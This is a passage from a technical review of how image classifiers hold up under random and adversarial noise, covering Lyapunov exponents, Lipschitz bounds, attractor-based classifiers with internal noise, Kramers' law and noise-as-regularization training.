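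In a further experiment, Han and colleagues trained one small network to tell CIFAR-10 images with high estimated robustness from those with low, and another to do the same for confidence. The first was right on 92% of test images and the second on 58%. They conclude that their estimator identifies vulnerable images better than confidence does. The experiment shows more directly that robustness to noise has visible causes. Images with low robustness tended to have muted colours and objects that blended into the background, while robust ones tended to be bright, with strong contrast.

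Robustness also varied between classes. Noise changed the CIFAR-10 network's predictions less often for frogs than for aeroplanes, a difference that an average over all classes would hide.

### When a straight line is not enough

The Taylor estimator assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate over the distance the noise moves the input. Curvature can break this assumption. For the CIFAR-10 photograph that lay 0.5 inside a ball of radius 192, noise with σ = 0.25 changed about half of the decisions. The Taylor estimator would predict 2.3%, because it uses only the slope at the photograph.

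Averaging over many noisy copies corrects this error almost completely. If the margin is 192² minus the squared distance from the ball's centre, it is about 192 at the clean photograph. Noise adds an average of dσ² = 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192 to the squared distance, so the average margin on noisy copies is close to zero. With enough copies, the MMSE estimator therefore gives the correct flip rate of about 50%. This is consistent with the error bounds that Han and colleagues prove for quadratic boundaries. Their bound for the Taylor estimator contains the largest curvature, while their bound for the MMSE estimator contains only the difference between the largest and average curvature, which is zero for a ball.

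Averaging is less effective when the score levels off away from the boundary. In the earlier two-class example with squared-error training and σ = 0.5, the linear estimate of the flip rate at a distance of 1 from the boundary was 0.014%, but the true rate was 2.3%. Averaging over all noise draws lowers the score from 0.76 to 0.69 and raises the slope from 0.42 to 0.46. This raises the estimate to 0.14%, a sixteenth of the true rate. The estimate is still too low because the straight line fits the typical noisy copy, and flips come from rare copies near the boundary, where the slope is different.

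The size of the error therefore can't be inferred from σ alone. A tester can check the estimator on a small sample of images by drawing noisy copies of each and comparing the observed flip rate with the predicted one. The sample should include images with both high and low predicted flip rates.

### From flip rates to accuracy

To predict accuracy, a tester also needs to know which answers on clean images are right. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean images, and noise changes 4% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy under noise is then between 86.4% and 88.4%, depending on how many of the changed wrong answers become right. Wrong answers may well change more often than right ones, since Storm and colleagues found higher exponents on misclassified digits.

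A single average across all images discards information about the vulnerable ones. Suppose that m/(σ‖∇m‖) is 5 for 90% of the images and 0.5 for the rest. The flip rate is then 3.1%, almost all of it from the vulnerable 10%. But the average ratio is 4.55, and putting that into the formula gives a flip rate of only 0.0003%. The correct method is to calculate a flip rate for each image and then average the rates. Averaging the exponent across images has the same weakness and also omits the margins.

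### Growth of adversarial changes across whole networks

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) summarizes a network with a single number, the susceptibility ratio. This is the size of the change in the network's scores divided by the size of the adversarial input change that caused it. Kent takes the geometric mean of the ratio over many images and attack sizes so that a few extreme values don't dominate.

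Kent trained networks on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. Five were residual networks with 18 to 152 layers, and the rest were simpler convolutional networks with 2 to 64 layers and 32 to 256 channels. The attack took five gradient steps to change the scores as much as possible with a perturbation of fixed size. Kent used only test images that every trained network had classified correctly, which excludes many of the images whose classification is most likely to change.

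In an example with 32 images, the difference between the clean and attacked states grew about 747-fold on its way through the 18-layer network. Kent converts this into an exponent of ln(747)/18, or about 0.368 per layer. The averages for the five residual networks were similar:

| Layers | 18 | 34 | 50 | 101 | 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility ratio | 781 | 791 | 854 | 893 | 847 |

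The 152-layer network amplifies attacks only 8% more in total than the 18-layer network. Dividing the logarithm of total amplification by the number of layers gives an exponent of 0.370 for 18 layers and 0.044 for 152, which makes the deeper network look far more stable. Total amplification is more useful for comparing the sensitivity of final scores.

These ratios are also large because Kent measures size as the root-mean-square change per coordinate, and an image has far more coordinates than the 101 scores. If the images have 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio of Euclidean lengths is smaller by a factor of √(150,528/101), or about 39. The 747-fold growth then becomes 19-fold, and the exponent falls from 0.368 to 0.165.

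Simple convolutional networks were much more sensitive after training. With 32 channels and random weights, the ratio on random inputs rose from 0.75 at 2 layers to 109 at 32 layers, then fell to 96 at 64. After training, the ratios on photographs at the same depths were 579, 3,163 and 2,046. Kent changed both the weights and the inputs between these measurements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

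Kent also generated random perturbations for comparison, but the reported ratios are for adversarial ones. Random perturbations can have much smaller ratios because there are only 101 scores, so at most 101 input directions can affect them to first order. If the attack on the 18-layer network found the most sensitive direction, random perturbations would have an average ratio of about 2 to 20 in Kent's units, compared with 781 for the attack. The exact value depends on how many directions strongly affect the scores, which the susceptibility ratio doesn't measure.

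Networks with higher susceptibility ratios were generally less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.911 at a perturbation size of 0.01. The relationship was weak among the residual networks, which all had similar ratios. Kent describes only one attack, so both the ratio and the accuracy depend on how well that attack works. The strong correlation is evidence that large differences in sensitivity matter for attacks on networks trained in the same way, but it doesn't establish the same relationship for random noise.

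Kent's estimate of how large an attack must be to change a decision depends on the margin as well as the ratio. In one example, the two highest of five scores are 2.1 and 0.6. They tie if both become 1.35, which is a change of about 0.47 in Kent's units. With a susceptibility ratio of 25, the estimated attack size is 0.47/25, or 0.019. Kent warns that this estimate can greatly exceed the certified radius, because the ratio is an average and some directions or images may be more sensitive.

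Kent nevertheless doubts that such radii are a good measure of robustness. In a hypothetical example, an attack moves one network's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and another's from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. Only the second network changes its decision, but its probabilities move a third as much. Kent's preference for the second network makes sense for someone who uses the probabilities themselves, but a flip rate counts only changes of decision.

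### Lipschitz constants and certified accuracy

A second comparison uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abduweili and Liu (2024) trained networks of different shapes on handwritten digits and used a verification program to measure their certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Selected results, ordered by Lipschitz constant, show a rough trend with clear exceptions.

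| Network | Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, strong weight decay | 40.1 | 94.0% | 84.1% |
| 2 layers, 512 neurons wide | 68.9 | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| 3 layers, 128 neurons wide | 89.5 | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| 4 layers, 512 neurons wide | 94.5 | 97.1% | 59.3% |
| 4 layers, small starting weights | 99.7 | 92.8% | 72.0% |
| 4 layers, 128 neurons wide | 102.5 | 96.5% | 58.3% |
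| 4 layers, large starting weights | 819.6 | 97.4% | 0% |

The network trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has by far the lowest Lipschitz constant but not the highest certified accuracy. Two other networks have constants of 99.7 and 102.5, yet their certified accuracies differ by almost 14 points. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that margins also affect robustness and that their analysis leaves them out.

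Differences in margin could explain these exceptions, but the verification method may also contribute. The method bounds the range of possible values at each layer, and these bounds tend to become looser with depth. A deep network may therefore have a lower certified accuracy partly because its robustness is harder to prove. Testing with random noise avoids this problem because a tester can count how many decisions change. The table also shows that the network with the lowest certified accuracy can have the highest clean accuracy, so a correlation between stability and clean accuracy is a poor substitute for a noise test.

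### Are exponents near zero a sign of robustness?

Some researchers expect networks to work best at criticality, the border between the ordered and chaotic phases. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, tested this on 80 ImageNet networks with public weights. All had a positive largest FTLE, and those with exponents closer to zero were generally more accurate.

Network size did not fully explain the relationship. Statistical models based only on measures of dynamics explained 32% to 50% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for models based only on the numbers of parameters and modules. The largest singular value, which was not divided by depth, was also related to accuracy.

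A newer training recipe allows a closer comparison because it leaves the architecture unchanged. It raised accuracy by a median of 2.81% and lowered the largest singular value by a median of 0.27, but the changes in singular value varied widely, with an interquartile range of 17.7. A recipe can also shrink the scores without making decisions more stable. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give the true class a probability slightly below 1, which discourages very large scores and can lower the margins along with the singular values.

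Vock and Meisel added the penalty α(λ_t − λ)² to the training loss of a small digit classifier to push its exponent λ toward a target λ_t, with α setting the penalty's strength. They tried targets of −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Accuracy was highest with exponents near zero and a moderate penalty. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of existing networks because the researchers changed the exponent themselves.

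But the best exponent depends on the input scale. The experiment used pixel values from −1 to 1. With values from 0 to 1, an equivalent network, also with three layers of weights, would have an exponent ln(2)/3, or about 0.23, higher. That difference is larger than the gap between neighbouring target exponents in the experiment. The results therefore support a best level of sensitivity for this network and input scale, not a universal best exponent of zero.

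Vock and Meisel say the penalty improves robustness, meaning that the results depended less on the starting weights. They measured the accuracy of the 80 networks and the digit classifier on clean images. They also warn against too much contraction. When they trained an image generator repeatedly on its own output, its exponents became negative after about 25 generations and its images became nearly identical. A classifier trained on those images did no better than chance. The penalty prevented this collapse, and the classifier's accuracy was 94.7% after 40 generations.

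In later work, networks with an exponent near zero had lower accuracy. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) used a rule that adjusts each neuron separately. The rule strengthens some of a neuron's incoming weights if its output varies little between images, and weakens them if its output varies a lot. Without any other training, the rule brought the exponent near zero in networks that started with very weak or very strong connections.

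Vock and Meisel then combined the rule with ordinary training on handwritten digits, using networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Ordinary training alone produced the highest accuracy, although the exponent rose well above zero. Stronger versions of the rule kept the exponent closer to zero but lowered accuracy. They found that the rule often changed the weights in a different direction from the one that reduced classification errors. The two studies are compatible, since the earlier penalty was part of the training loss and the later rule didn't use the labels. But they show that moving an exponent towards zero doesn't reliably improve accuracy, even on inputs without noise.

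*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar association in networks that repeatedly apply self-attention, which combines information from different parts of an input. The most accurate networks had slightly positive exponents of about 0.1. Only networks with normalization layers, which rescale the state, reached high accuracy, and these layers also kept exponents near zero. Normalization may therefore explain both the high accuracy and the near-zero exponents, without the exponents causing the higher accuracy.

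To test whether exponents predict robustness to noise, one would add noise to the same set of images for many networks and measure each network's flip rate. Accuracy under noise would be misleading on its own, because a network with higher clean accuracy starts with more correct answers. A fair test would compare how well the exponent and the average of Φ(−m/(σ‖∇m‖)) over the images predict the measured flip rate. If the exponent added no predictive power beyond that average, its association with clean accuracy would be of little use to someone worried about noise.

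### Can exponents detect an attack?

Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018), in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, instead proposed using Lyapunov exponents to decide whether an individual image is adversarial. They calculated the exponents from the image itself, without using the classifier. They placed the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit in a row and treated them as successive measurements of a system. The exponents estimate how quickly similar stretches of this sequence diverge.

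An outlier detector learned the usual range of exponents from 200 clean digits. In a test on 100 adversarial and 200 clean images, it flagged every adversarial image but also 16.5% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 165 false alarms for each real attack.

Random noise can also change the exponents. Prabhu and colleagues tried seven kinds of noise, and Gaussian noise whose strength varied across the image had the clearest effect. After they added 100 noisy images to the detector's training data, the false-alarm rate was 15% and the detector missed one attack. That is three fewer false alarms than before on 200 clean test images, a difference that could easily be chance. They report that the detector still distinguished adversarial images from noisy ones when the perturbations were of similar size, but they do not give a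 false-alarm rate for the noisy images alone.

Detection depended heavily on the attack. With four exponents, the detector caught every image from one common gradient attack, but only 62% from a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which changes pixels according to the sign of the gradient. It caught 4% from an attack that concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels. A separate detector trained on other attacks did much better on most unfamiliar attacks, but only slightly better than chance on the one that changes few pixels.

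Because the exponents are computed only from the pixels, they can't measure how close an image is to a particular classifier's decision boundary. The same perturbed image could fool one network but not another, and its exponents would be identical in both cases. The exponents also depend on pixel order, so reading the same image column by column instead of row by row could change them. The method probably detects unusual texture, which is easier to find on the plain black background of a digit than in a grainy photograph.

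Kent raises a more general objection to classifying inputs by their exponents, an approach that Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno also took in 2020. An exponent is informative only when compared with those of similar inputs, and an adversarial image need not be unusually sensitive to further changes. In the attack that Storm and colleagues followed from a 9 to a 4, the exponent fell again once the image had crossed into the wrong class, which supports this objection. A detector based on high exponents could therefore miss a strong attack and flag an unaltered but ambiguous digit.

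*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) uses stability to detect adversarial images. The method repeatedly disturbs an image along the classifier's loss gradient and applies a correction designed to keep normal images near their starting point, while adversarial images should drift away. This test depends on the classifier, unlike the pixel exponents. Random noise is still difficult for it because a harmless noisy image close to a decision boundary may also drift.

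## What happens when noise acts while a classifier is settling on its answer?

Some classifiers have a state that changes under a single rule until it settles, and the final state determines the class. A final state that nearby states converge to is called an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction. If the input is the starting state and each class has its own attractor, the decision boundaries are the edges between basins.

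Noise in the input shifts the classifier's starting state once, and it changes the decision only if it moves that state into another basin of attraction. Noise inside the classifier acts the whole time, so it can push the state into another basin long after the state has settled.

### A single disturbance of the starting state

A system with one coordinate x is enough to show the difference. Suppose x follows the equation dx/dt = x − x³, so it stays still at −1, 0 and 1. Every positive start leads to 1 and every negative start to −1, which gives two classes with a boundary at 0. The state moves like a ball rolling through thick oil over a landscape of height V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has two valleys, each 1/4 below the top of the hill between them.

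Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes a clean input at x = 1 across the decision boundary at x = 0 in Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of draws. It pushes a clean input at x = 0.1 across in 42% of draws. Without further noise, the side on which the displaced input starts determines the answer, however long the system runs.

Settling erases any disturbance that stays within the basin, so a finite-time Lyapunov exponent can be misleading. For an input at 0.1, a tiny disturbance has grown 1.7-fold by time 3, when the state reaches 0.9, and the exponent is +0.18. By time 10, the disturbance has shrunk to about two millionths of its original size, and the exponent is −1.31. The input is 0.1 from the edge in both calculations, so a strongly negative exponent is a sign that the state has settled but doesn't show that the input was far from the edge.

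In high dimensions, a state can often stay in the same basin despite a large amount of random noise. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network that recovers stored patterns and has far more visible neurons, which receive the input, than hidden ones. The network can still recover the pattern when very strong Gaussian noise is added to the visible neurons' starting values, provided these neurons change much more slowly than the hidden ones. Each hidden neuron combines signals from many visible ones, so most of the independent noise cancels, much as it does near a flat boundary in high dimensions.

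### Noise that never stops

Noise that acts throughout adds a random term to the equation:

dx = (x − x³)dt + σdW.

W is a continuous random walk. Over time t, the noise term alone would move the state by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ√t. Here σ is the strength of noise acting over time, so its values are not comparable with the pixel noise levels in earlier tests.

The state now jitters around its attractor, with a standard deviation of about σ/2 when the noise is weak. Now and then, enough pushes in the same direction carry it over the hill. Kramers' law approximates the average time this takes. In the form given by Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, a review of its proofs and limits, the law for this system is

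mean switching time ≈ 2π/√(V″(1)·|V″(0)|) × e^(2ΔV/σ²),

where ΔV is the height of the hill above the valley and V″ is the curvature of the landscape. With ΔV = 1/4, V″(1) = 2 and V″(0) = −1, the mean time is about 4.44 × e^(1/(2σ²)). This is about 1,150 time units at σ = 0.3 and only 33 at σ = 0.5.

When noise is weak, the waiting time is approximately exponentially distributed, so the share of runs that switch within time T is about 1 − e^(−T/mean). Over 10 time units, about 0.9% of runs switch at σ = 0.3 and about 26% at σ = 0.5.

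Kramers' law holds in the limit of small noise, so the approximation is weaker at the higher noise level. For a system with one coordinate, Berglund also gives an exact integral for the mean time. It comes to about 1,256 at σ = 0.3 and 41 at σ = 0.5, so Kramers' values are 9% and 20% too low. With the exact means, about 0.8% and 22% of runs switch.

The mean switching time depends far more on the height of the hill between the attractors than on the behavior close to them. The system dx/dt = x − x³/4 has attractors at −2 and 2. Small disturbances shrink near the attractors and grow on the hilltop at the same rates as in the first system. But the hill is four times as high, and at σ = 0.5 the mean switching time is about 13,000 instead of 33. *From Flows to Maps* (2026) points out that escape from a basin depends on information that isn't contained in the local growth rates at the attractor.

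That paper studies bounded noise, which never exceeds a fixed strength. If that strength is below a certain threshold, escape is impossible. In the first system, the pull back towards x = 1 reaches at most 0.385 on the way to the hilltop, so noise that always stays below 0.385 can never move a settled state into the other basin. Gaussian noise has no maximum strength, so it eventually causes a switch.

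Most networks with many neurons have no landscape of this kind, because two neurons need not influence each other equally. Berglund describes a replacement called the quasipotential, which measures how much the noise must work against the system's own motion to bring it to a given point. Its lowest value on the basin edge determines how steeply the mean escape time rises as the noise weakens, but not the factor in front of the exponential.

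### Planting one attractor per class

Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, built an image classifier from the continuous-variable firing-rate model, which neuroscientists use to describe groups of interacting neurons. Each pixel sets the starting value of one neuron, and the values then follow

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + (1/√N) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = x²/(c + x²).

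N is the number of neurons, c is a positive constant and the matrix A contains the connection strengths. The first term makes each neuron's value decay, while the second adds input from the other neurons.

An attractor requires these two terms to cancel. Chicchi and colleagues choose a target pattern for each class, with every neuron set to either zero or a fixed positive value. They construct A so that it multiplies each pattern's f-values by a constant λ, chosen to balance the decay exactly. Training adjusts the rest of A to send each image to its class's pattern, but it can't change the patterns. The construction doesn't ensure that the patterns attract nearby states, but they did after training.

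In a related version of the model, the researchers planted 36 random patterns in a network of 49 neurons and started it from noisy copies of them. Before training, the network removed uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 but not always noise between −0.3 and 0.3. After training, it could remove the larger noise too, so training had widened the basins.

The classifier picks the class whose pattern best matches the final state. Without internal noise, it correctly classified 99.9% of 7-by-7-pixel test images of three letters and 97.2% of handwritten digits from MNIST.

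Chicchi and colleagues then added random noise to every neuron while the state was evolving. They multiplied it by a factor that falls to zero as the state approaches any of the planted patterns, so that the noise acts mainly on the way to an answer. They trained a separate network for each noise strength and averaged the results over five repetitions. On clean digits, internal noise made little difference:

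| Internal noise σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean digits | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.2% |

On the letters, accuracy stayed between 99.8% and 99.9%.

The differences were larger for damaged images. One test replaced a share p of the pixels with random values between 0 and 1, and another added a random value between −p and p to every pixel. On a black background, replacing 20% of the pixels produces the same root-mean-square change as adding values between −0.45 and 0.45. In both tests, networks with internal noise lost less accuracy than the network without it, and the network with the strongest noise that still allowed training to succeed lost the least. For digits, that noise level was σ = 1.0, and accuracy on undamaged images was the same as without internal noise. Chicchi and colleagues show these results as curves and give no accuracy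 figures for damaged images in the text.

Chicchi and colleagues use "random adversarial attacks" to mean random noise that is not chosen to exploit a weakness of the network. They describe the attacks as non-targeted and leave resistance to targeted attacks as an open question, so the results are not evidence of adversarial robustness.

A further test used about 3,600 colour photographs of five kinds of flower. A network already trained on other photographs turned each image into features, and the researchers added Gaussian noise to these features instead of the pixels. Internal noise helped again, but the result doesn't show how the whole system would respond to a grainy photograph.

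### Noise that stays on at the attractor

*Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (Gagliani, Pacifico and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, keeps the noise active after the state has settled. Its equation adds the term ε Σⱼ Gᵢⱼηⱼ, where each ηⱼ is an independent noise source, ε sets the overall strength, and the matrix G determines how strongly each source affects each neuron. If G is the identity matrix, every neuron receives independent noise of equal strength. Other choices of G can make the noise stronger in some neurons than in others, or let one source affect several neurons.

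Gagliani and colleagues trained three kinds of network on clean MNIST digits. The first had no internal noise, and they trained only the connections A. The second had independent noise of fixed strength, and they again trained only A. In the third, they trained both A and G, with a penalty that stopped training from switching the noise off. They then tested all the networks on clean and damaged digits. In the table, "pixel noise" is Gaussian noise added to the image before the network starts.

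| Internal noise | Clean digits | Pixel noise σ = 0.5 | Pixel noise σ = 0.8 | Impulse noise | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.58% | 28.01% | 16.30% | 60.38% | 24.47% | 82.77% |
| Fixed, ε = 0.05 | 98.76% | 43.60% | 23.14% | 73.50% | 25.82% | 82.69% |
| Fixed, ε = 0.1 | 98.68% | 50.40% | 30.70% | 80.62% | 30.52% | 82.22% |
| Trained G | 99.08% | 80.02% | 51.00% | 94.41% | 54.24% | 84.84% |

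Internal noise made the most striking difference under pixel noise with σ = 0.8, where it raised accuracy from 16.30% to 51.00%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the network without internal noise did little better than chance. The network with internal noise still misclassified about half of the images. Neither network had trained on damaged digits.

Fixed noise with ε = 0.1 accounts for 14.4 points of the 34.7-point gain. The rest came with training G, which could change both the pattern of the noise and its strength. Separating these effects would require comparing accuracy under the trained noise with accuracy under independent noise of the same total strength. Gagliani and colleagues compared the two for the distances between attractors, but not for accuracy. Internal noise had little effect on accuracy for motion-blurred images, and fixed noise slightly lowered it.

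They report that the trained networks are just as accurate with the internal noise switched off. Their classifier averages the state over the late part of a run before choosing the nearest attractor, and this average is close to the path the state would have followed without noise. If the accuracy result holds, the benefit comes from the connections the network learned under noise, and the finished classifier can run without noise. Training with noise probably helps because the noise sometimes pushes an image's state over a nearby basin edge, which raises the loss, so training moves the edges away from the images.

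The match can't be exact for every input, though. In the one-coordinate example, an input at 0.1 always reaches the attractor at 1 without noise. With σ = 0.3, about a third of runs from the same start reach the other attractor first, and averaging late states can't correct them. The two versions can agree only if such cases are rare or their errors cancel out across the test set.

Gagliani and colleagues' first explanation for why training G improves accuracy is that it leaves the attractors further apart relative to the noise. Weak noise spreads the state around each attractor into a Gaussian cloud whose covariance Σ satisfies JΣ + ΣJᵀ + D = 0, where J is the Jacobian of the dynamics at the attractor and D is the covariance of the noise per unit of time. Networks with a trained G had better-separated clouds than networks with independent noise of similar strength.

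But runs can still switch between attractors whose clouds are well separated. In the example with one coordinate, J = −2 and D = σ², so the cloud has a standard deviation of σ/2. At σ = 0.5, the attractors are eight standard deviations apart, and the edge is four from each. A Gaussian cloud would have only 0.003% of its probability beyond the edge, yet about a quarter of runs switch within 10 time units. The cloud describes ordinary jitter near the attractor but gives little information about rare, large excursions.

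Planting attractors can also create unwanted resting states. With the patterns used for ten digits, Gagliani and colleagues calculate that there are at least 3¹⁰ (59,049) such states, though many are unstable. The classifier can therefore settle in a state that doesn't represent any class. Noise could help by pushing the state out of a shallow basin. In Chicchi and colleagues' design, the noise fades only near the planted patterns, so it would keep acting on a state stuck elsewhere. Neither study measured how often noise frees a stuck state.

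### When switching corrects more errors than it causes

Noise during settling can improve decisions if wrong answers are easier to leave than right ones. Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues studied this effect in *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* (2021), using a model of how people judge fluctuating evidence, such as which of two flickering discs is brighter. The evidence remains present during the decision and tilts the landscape towards the right answer, so the hill between the two valleys is lower from the wrong side than from the right one. Because switching times depend exponentially on the hill's height, even a small tilt makes switches from wrong to right much faster than the reverse.

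Adding a constant push of 0.1 to the earlier example gives

dx = (x − x³ + 0.1)dt + σdW.

The hill now rises 0.158 above the wrong valley and 0.357 above the right one. At σ = 0.3, Kramers' law gives a mean time of about 164 to leave the wrong valley and 11,900 to leave the right one.

Prat-Ortega and colleagues calculate the accuracy at time T as

P = P₀e^(−kT) + P_∞(1 − e^(−kT)),

where P₀ is the share of runs that first settle on the right answer, k is the sum of the two switching rates, and P_∞ is the accuracy after a very long time. Suppose that noise in the input has left 80% of runs in the right valley. The table gives the accuracy that follows from this formula, with and without a lasting tilt. The values for σ = 0.5 are rougher because Kramers' law is less accurate there.

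| Internal noise | Evidence after the start | Accuracy at T = 10 | at T = 100 | at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| σ = 0.3 | None | 79% | 75% | 55% |
| σ = 0.5 | None | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| σ = 0.3 | Tilt of 0.1 | 81% | 89% | 99% |
| σ = 0.5 | Tilt of 0.1 | 80% | 81% | 81% |

Without a tilt, both valleys are equally deep, so switching between them gradually destroys the answer. A tilt toward the correct valley lets moderate noise fix most of the initial errors if it has enough time, but stronger noise also drives many runs out of that valley.

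Noise isn't always needed to reach the right answer, however. In simulations by Prat-Ortega and colleagues, the state started near the middle, and without noise the tilt always carried it to the correct side. As noise increased, accuracy fell, partly recovered when corrections became common, and fell again when errors became common too. The recovery appeared only if the evidence lasted long enough. Internal noise is therefore most useful when something else has already put the state in the wrong basin.

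Some evidence suggests that people's decisions work this way. In an earlier experiment, 21 people judged the brightness of flickering discs shown for 1 to 5 seconds. The flickers that most influenced their answers came early in short displays and later in long ones. The model reproduced this change with the same settings for all durations, because longer displays leave more time for a switch. But in a preliminary analysis of a new experiment, Prat-Ortega and colleagues found that only some participants partly regained accuracy as the fluctuations grew stronger.

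The image classifiers of Chicchi, Gagliani and their colleagues resemble the rows without lasting evidence. The image sets only the starting state, so the barriers between attractors are the same for every image. Once a state has settled in the wrong class's basin, noise has no systematic tendency to move it to the right one. This makes it more likely that the classifiers' gains came mainly from training under noise, or from escaping unwanted resting states, than from correcting settled answers.

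### Choosing when to read the answer

An early readout may happen before the state has settled. In the example without noise or tilt, an input that starts at 0.1 takes about 3.0 time units to reach 0.9, and one that starts at 0.01 takes 5.3. Each tenfold reduction in the starting distance from the edge adds 2.3 time units. The most ambiguous inputs therefore need the most time, and noise can also push them the wrong way most easily.

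With a single coordinate, the sign of x gives the answer before the state settles, but with many coordinates the nearest attractor can change along the way. In *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) found that a noise-free neural ODE with planted attractors gave most inputs the right label well before reaching an attractor. Some labels switched back and forth first, and some inputs needed more time than the network had in training. The researchers recommend their classifier for making the decision process easier to study, since it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters but required more computation.

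A late readout gives continuing noise more chances to cause a switch. At σ = 0.5 and without a tilt, 26% of runs have switched at least once by time 10, but about 23% are on the wrong side because some have switched back. By time 100, the share on the wrong side is practically 50%, and the final state no longer contains any information about the input. At σ = 0.3, the share at time 100 is still only 8%.

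Averaging the last part of a run, as Gagliani and colleagues do, removes jitter around an attractor but can't restore an answer after a switch. Making the noise fade near the attractors, as Chicchi and colleagues do, reduces late switches but also makes the state less likely to leave a wrong answer once it has settled there. Neither study reports accuracy at a range of readout times. A tester could measure this by leaving the internal noise on, recording the predicted class at regular intervals and repeating each run with fresh noise. If accuracy rises and then falls, the peak is the best time to read the answer at that noise strength.

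## Does training with noise, or for stability, make decisions hold better?

A designer can try to make a classifier's decisions hold under noise by adding noise during training or by training the network to amplify disturbances less. The two approaches overlap, because adding a little noise has almost the same effect as penalizing the amplification of disturbances. Either can make a network less sensitive without making any decision more robust to noise, so a claimed gain needs to be checked against actual errors.

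### What small noise adds to the training loss

Suppose a network with output f(x) learns by minimizing the squared error ‖f(x) − y‖², where y is the target. During training, every input receives fresh noise n with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If the noise is small, the output changes from f(x) to about

f(x) + Jn + ½q(n).

J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input. The term q(n) accounts for curvature, and its k-th entry is nᵀH_k n, where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the k-th output. If e = f(x) − y is the error on the clean input, the squared error on the noisy input is approximately

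‖e‖² + 2e·Jn + ‖Jn‖² + e·q(n).

The noise has mean zero, so the second term disappears on average. The noise coordinates are independent, so ‖Jn‖² averages σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. Similarly, nᵀH_k n averages σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H_k, written tr H_k. The average loss is therefore

‖e‖² + σ²(Σ J_ij² + Σ e_k tr H_k).

Bishop published this result in 1995 in *Training with noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization*. Tikhonov regularization adds a penalty to the loss so that training favours smoother or smaller solutions.

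The curvature term can be positive or negative early in training, but it vanishes near a good fit. There, the output for each input is close to the average target of similar inputs, so the errors e cancel across examples. This leaves only the penalty σ² Σ J_ij².

The sum of the squared entries of J equals the sum of its squared singular values, which is the number of input coordinates times the square of the average growth. Noise training therefore penalizes average growth, regardless of how it is divided among directions. Suppose one network with ten outputs has a single nonzero singular value of 10, and another has ten singular values of 3.16. Both sums are 100, so the penalty is the same, but an adversary can move the first network's output about three times as far. With a single output, J has only one nonzero singular value, so lowering the average growth also lowers the worst-case growth.

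Training with noise penalizes a network's sensitivity to its input much less than training against attacks of the same length does. Suppose a network with one output fits an input perfectly and its derivative there has length s. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate adds σ²s² to the loss on average, while an attack of length ε adds about ε²s². To match an attack of length 0.5, the noise needs σ = 0.5. In d = 784 dimensions, the typical length of that noise is 14, which is √d = 28 times the length of the attack. Noise that strong may be well outside the range where the approximation holds.

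### When the penalty moves the boundary

A smaller Jacobian doesn't always make a decision safer. Suppose the input is one number x, the two classes lie at x = 1 and x = −1 with targets +1 and −1, and the network's output is wx. Without noise, the best weight is w = 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the input, the average loss is (w − 1)² + σ²w², and the best weight is 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.8 for σ = 0.5. The output is a fifth less sensitive to the input, but the boundary is still at x = 0, so the same noise still changes 2.3% of decisions.

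Noise training can help when more than one feature can separate the classes. Suppose the classes lie at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Any weights with w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1 fit the clean data perfectly, including (0, 10), which ignore the first coordinate. With those weights, the boundary lies only 0.1 from each class, and noise with σ = 0.1 changes 16% of decisions. Training with the same noise adds a penalty of σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for these weights. The best weights under this penalty point straight from one class to the other, and their penalty is only about 0.01. The boundary then lies about 1 from each class, and the noise practically never changes a decision.

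Noise affects cross-entropy loss differently, because the effect depends on how confident the network is. For two classes and a score that is linear in the input, small noise adds about ½σ²p(1 − p)s² to the loss, where p is the predicted probability of one class and s is the length of the score's gradient. Since p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1, weak noise adds little to the loss for inputs that the network already classifies confidently, even if a stronger disturbance could carry them across the decision boundary.

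The penalty also applies only at the training inputs, and the derivation doesn't extend it to new ones. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise was far less accurate on noisy test images than on noisy training images.

### Noise inside a recurrent network

A designer can also add the noise to the network's internal state. Lim, Erichson and colleagues, in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), analyzed this for recurrent networks, which read an input one piece at a time. Their state h follows

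dh = [Ah + a(Wh + Ux + b)]dt + noise,

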